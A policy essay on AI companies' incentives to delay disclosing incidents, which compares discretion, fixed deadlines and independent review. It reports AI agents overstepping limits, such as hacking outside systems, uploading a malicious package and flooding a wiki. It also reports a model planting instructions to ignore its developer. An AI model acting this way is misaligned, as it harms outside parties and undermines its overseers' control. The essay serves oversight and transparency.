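An episode made public in September 2026 suggests how a company's incentives affect when it discloses. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki where AI agents from OpenAI had been writing. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

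At the end of the same month, OpenAI disclosed the July extraction campaign, which no outsider had exposed, and named a Chinese competitor. OpenAI was the victim of that campaign, while the wiki incident was its own failure. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but one would expect this difference if embarrassment affected disclosure.

Embarrassment can also affect how a company explains an event, and a company that controls the timing of disclosure usually gets to explain first. After Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the test, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts, and its chief executive agreed that the company could have handled the matter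 better.

Liability is another reason to wait. A customer whose data leaked could use the company's own disclosure against it in court, and investors might do the same once the company is listed. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing by late October, so it may soon have to consider both risks.

However, a company can benefit from naming an attacker. Anthropic's February accusations against three Chinese developers supported its case for export controls, and OpenAI's announcement cast doubt on how Moonshot, a competitor, had built its models. If companies respond to these incentives, they will promptly disclose attacks by foreign rivals but wait much longer to disclose those they gain nothing by publicizing, such as an intern finding the system prompt in an afternoon, if they disclose them at all.

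Disclosure can also embarrass officials, even though they don't sell models. If an agency ignored a warning or acted on weak evidence, secrecy hides the mistake, and the people asking for secrecy may be the ones who made it. For example, readers could spot the impossible dates in the September accusation against DeepSeek only because the agencies had published a list of models, and the mistake might have survived in a classified briefing.

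### One testing error, four announcements

After a testing error in May 2026, several companies each controlled part of the story. The testing company Irregular had mistakenly run its tests in an environment with live internet access, while the models had been led to believe they had none. Models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.

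Irregular says it told the developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents within about a week, and OpenAI and Meta had acknowledged theirs by 7 August. That day, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* having asked the company whether other clients had had the same problem. A spokesperson said its investigation was ongoing and that they couldn't "go into further details". Irregular later said the relevant developers already knew by then. The public learned about Google's part from Bloomberg on 18 September, six weeks after Martin's article.

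Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, and Google may have needed time to deal with the three companies whose systems its model had entered. Security is a less convincing reason for the delay, because there was no attacker to alert and Irregular had said there were "no current open issues". Meanwhile, the public had an incomplete picture. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is better evidence of how developers manage their suppliers.

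The same thing could happen with an attack that works on several companies' models. The companies might announce their cases months apart, and readers might mistake one shared weakness for several unrelated ones. An organization that receives reports from all of them, such as the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed, could recognize the shared weakness and set a common disclosure date.

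### OpenAI's timetable for itself

OpenAI published its promised framework on 16 September, 11 days after acknowledging the wiki incident. The framework covers misalignment, in which a model acts against people's intentions without an attacker causing it. A company could easily use a similar timetable for disclosing attacks.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. OpenAI may issue an early notice, but it says security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose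 an incident can appeal to senior leadership if overruled.

Six or 12 business days is much shorter than the 64 days OpenAI took to disclose the July campaign. But attacks by outsiders always involve a third party, so under the same rules most of them would probably go on the slow track. Everyone who can prolong the delay works for OpenAI, and an appeal goes to the same leadership that, if Reuters was right, knew about the wiki incident and kept quiet.

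California law would give some protection to an employee who took the matter outside the company, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The harm from a concealed extraction campaign might fall far short of that threshold.

It also matters when the deadline starts. OpenAI released six cases with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes them as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, 11 months before publication. Both can be true if staff found that incident later. A deadline that starts when staff classify a case doesn't cover cases that nobody has looked at.

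Still, OpenAI did publish unflattering material. It reported that an unreleased model had written jailbreak-like instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A company that has committed to a process may find it harder to leave out cases like this.

### What a reviewer can see

Another option is to show the secret material to someone outside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has done this kind of work for several developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

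A METR review written under an earlier arrangement shows what such access can reveal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

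The review was about misaligned models, so it provides little evidence of how well Anthropic catches outside attackers. It does show that what a company withholds can make its safeguards look better than they are, whether or not anyone intended this, and people who read only the public version had no way to find out.

Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks. Even an unused veto could make reviewers more cautious, though. The terms had improved by November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had and whether the findings depended on what was missing.

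Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. That motive could be commercial, safety-related or both. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew roughly what they were missing.

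*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares one claim in the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than double. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public claim wasn't false, but readers would have thought it was more certain than it was. A reviewer could look for the same problem in a sentence like "some attempts succeeded".

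One reviewer can also work with several competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot assessment of risks from their internal AI agents in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A reviewer working with all four companies might have noticed in August that they were dealing with the same testing error.

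In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on outsiders' opaque judgement. Cotra argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is still young, and that companies don't make the kind of standardised claims an auditor could verify. The objection is strong when a reviewer has to judge whether a model is safe, but weaker when the question is whether to keep an attack secret for another month. That decision depends on much narrower questions, such as whether the method is already public, whether the fix works and whether the police have asked for more time. Outsiders can check many of the answers once the delay ends.

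### Three designs applied to the July campaign

The following comparison is an illustration. It applies three sets of rules, two of them invented, to the dates of OpenAI's campaign.

Under company discretion, OpenAI does what it actually did.

Under a fixed deadline, a company must publish 30 days after stopping an attack, or 60 days after detecting it, whichever comes first. A public authority can extend the deadline for particular details by 30 days at a time, up to 120 days in total, if it publishes a reason. Detection methods and exact prompts are exempt.

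Under independent review, the company gives a reviewer the full file within a week of stopping the attack. The reviewer can't publish the secrets, but can announce that a reason for withholding something no longer applies. The example assumes that the reviewer takes a week to reach a conclusion and that OpenAI then publishes immediately.

| What the public learns | Company discretion | Fixed deadline | Independent review |
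|---|---|---|---|
| The attack, its dates, rough size and general method | 30 September | 27 August | 17 August |
| Moonshot's name | 30 September | 26 September, after one extension | When OpenAI finishes its investigation, perhaps 30 September |
| Whether the evidence supports naming Moonshot | Not disclosed | Not required | The reviewer's opinion, together with the name |
| Exact prompts and detection methods | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld, with the reviewer's view on whether that is justified |

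The fixed deadline would have brought the main announcement forward by 34 days. OpenAI could have asked for more time to protect the method, but an honest authority would have had to refuse, because Panfilov and colleagues had already published it on 10 August. It's unclear when OpenAI detected the campaign, but the deadline is the same under either reading, because the 30 days from stopping the campaign run out first.

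Deciding when to release the name is harder. An unfinished investigation is a good reason for one extension, but the authority deciding on it would probably be an American agency, and American agencies were preparing to accuse Moonshot themselves. They could have extended the deadline so they could publish first, or refused an extension because they wanted another accusation on the record before talks with China. Requiring the authority to publish its reason would help only if the reason were specific enough to dispute.

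The reviewer would have had the full file by 4 August. Six days later, the researchers' paper removed the case for hiding the method, which gives the date of 17 August. That date assumes a fast reviewer. METR's review of Anthropic's August report came out on 20 October, at least seven weeks after the report. If the reviewer had taken seven weeks here, OpenAI would have published on 22 September, only eight days earlier than it did. A single decision about timing should take less work than a review of a risk report, but the reviewer would need staff ready to start at any moment.

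None of these dates would have helped the people who had posted agents' logs, because they needed a warning before 10 August. A separate duty to warn users at risk, like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, would have helped them more than an earlier account of the campaign.

The designs differ more if the company would rather never publish. A company with discretion would then publish nothing. A reviewer working under METR's November terms could say that something important was missing, but one working under a veto might not be able to say even that. Only the deadline obliges the company to publish anything, and only if lawmakers back it with a penalty large enough to deter the company from missing it.

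A company could still get around a deadline by treating one campaign as fifty small attempts, each below the threshold for a report, much as a listed company can decide that a breach isn't material. An agency that received only a short statement would be unlikely to notice. A reviewer who could read the logs would have a better chance, so it makes sense to combine a legal deadline with outside review. The reviewer would check what the company counted as an attack and whether its requests for more time were honest. The reviewer would also need funding that the company couldn't cut off. Anthropic already says that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.
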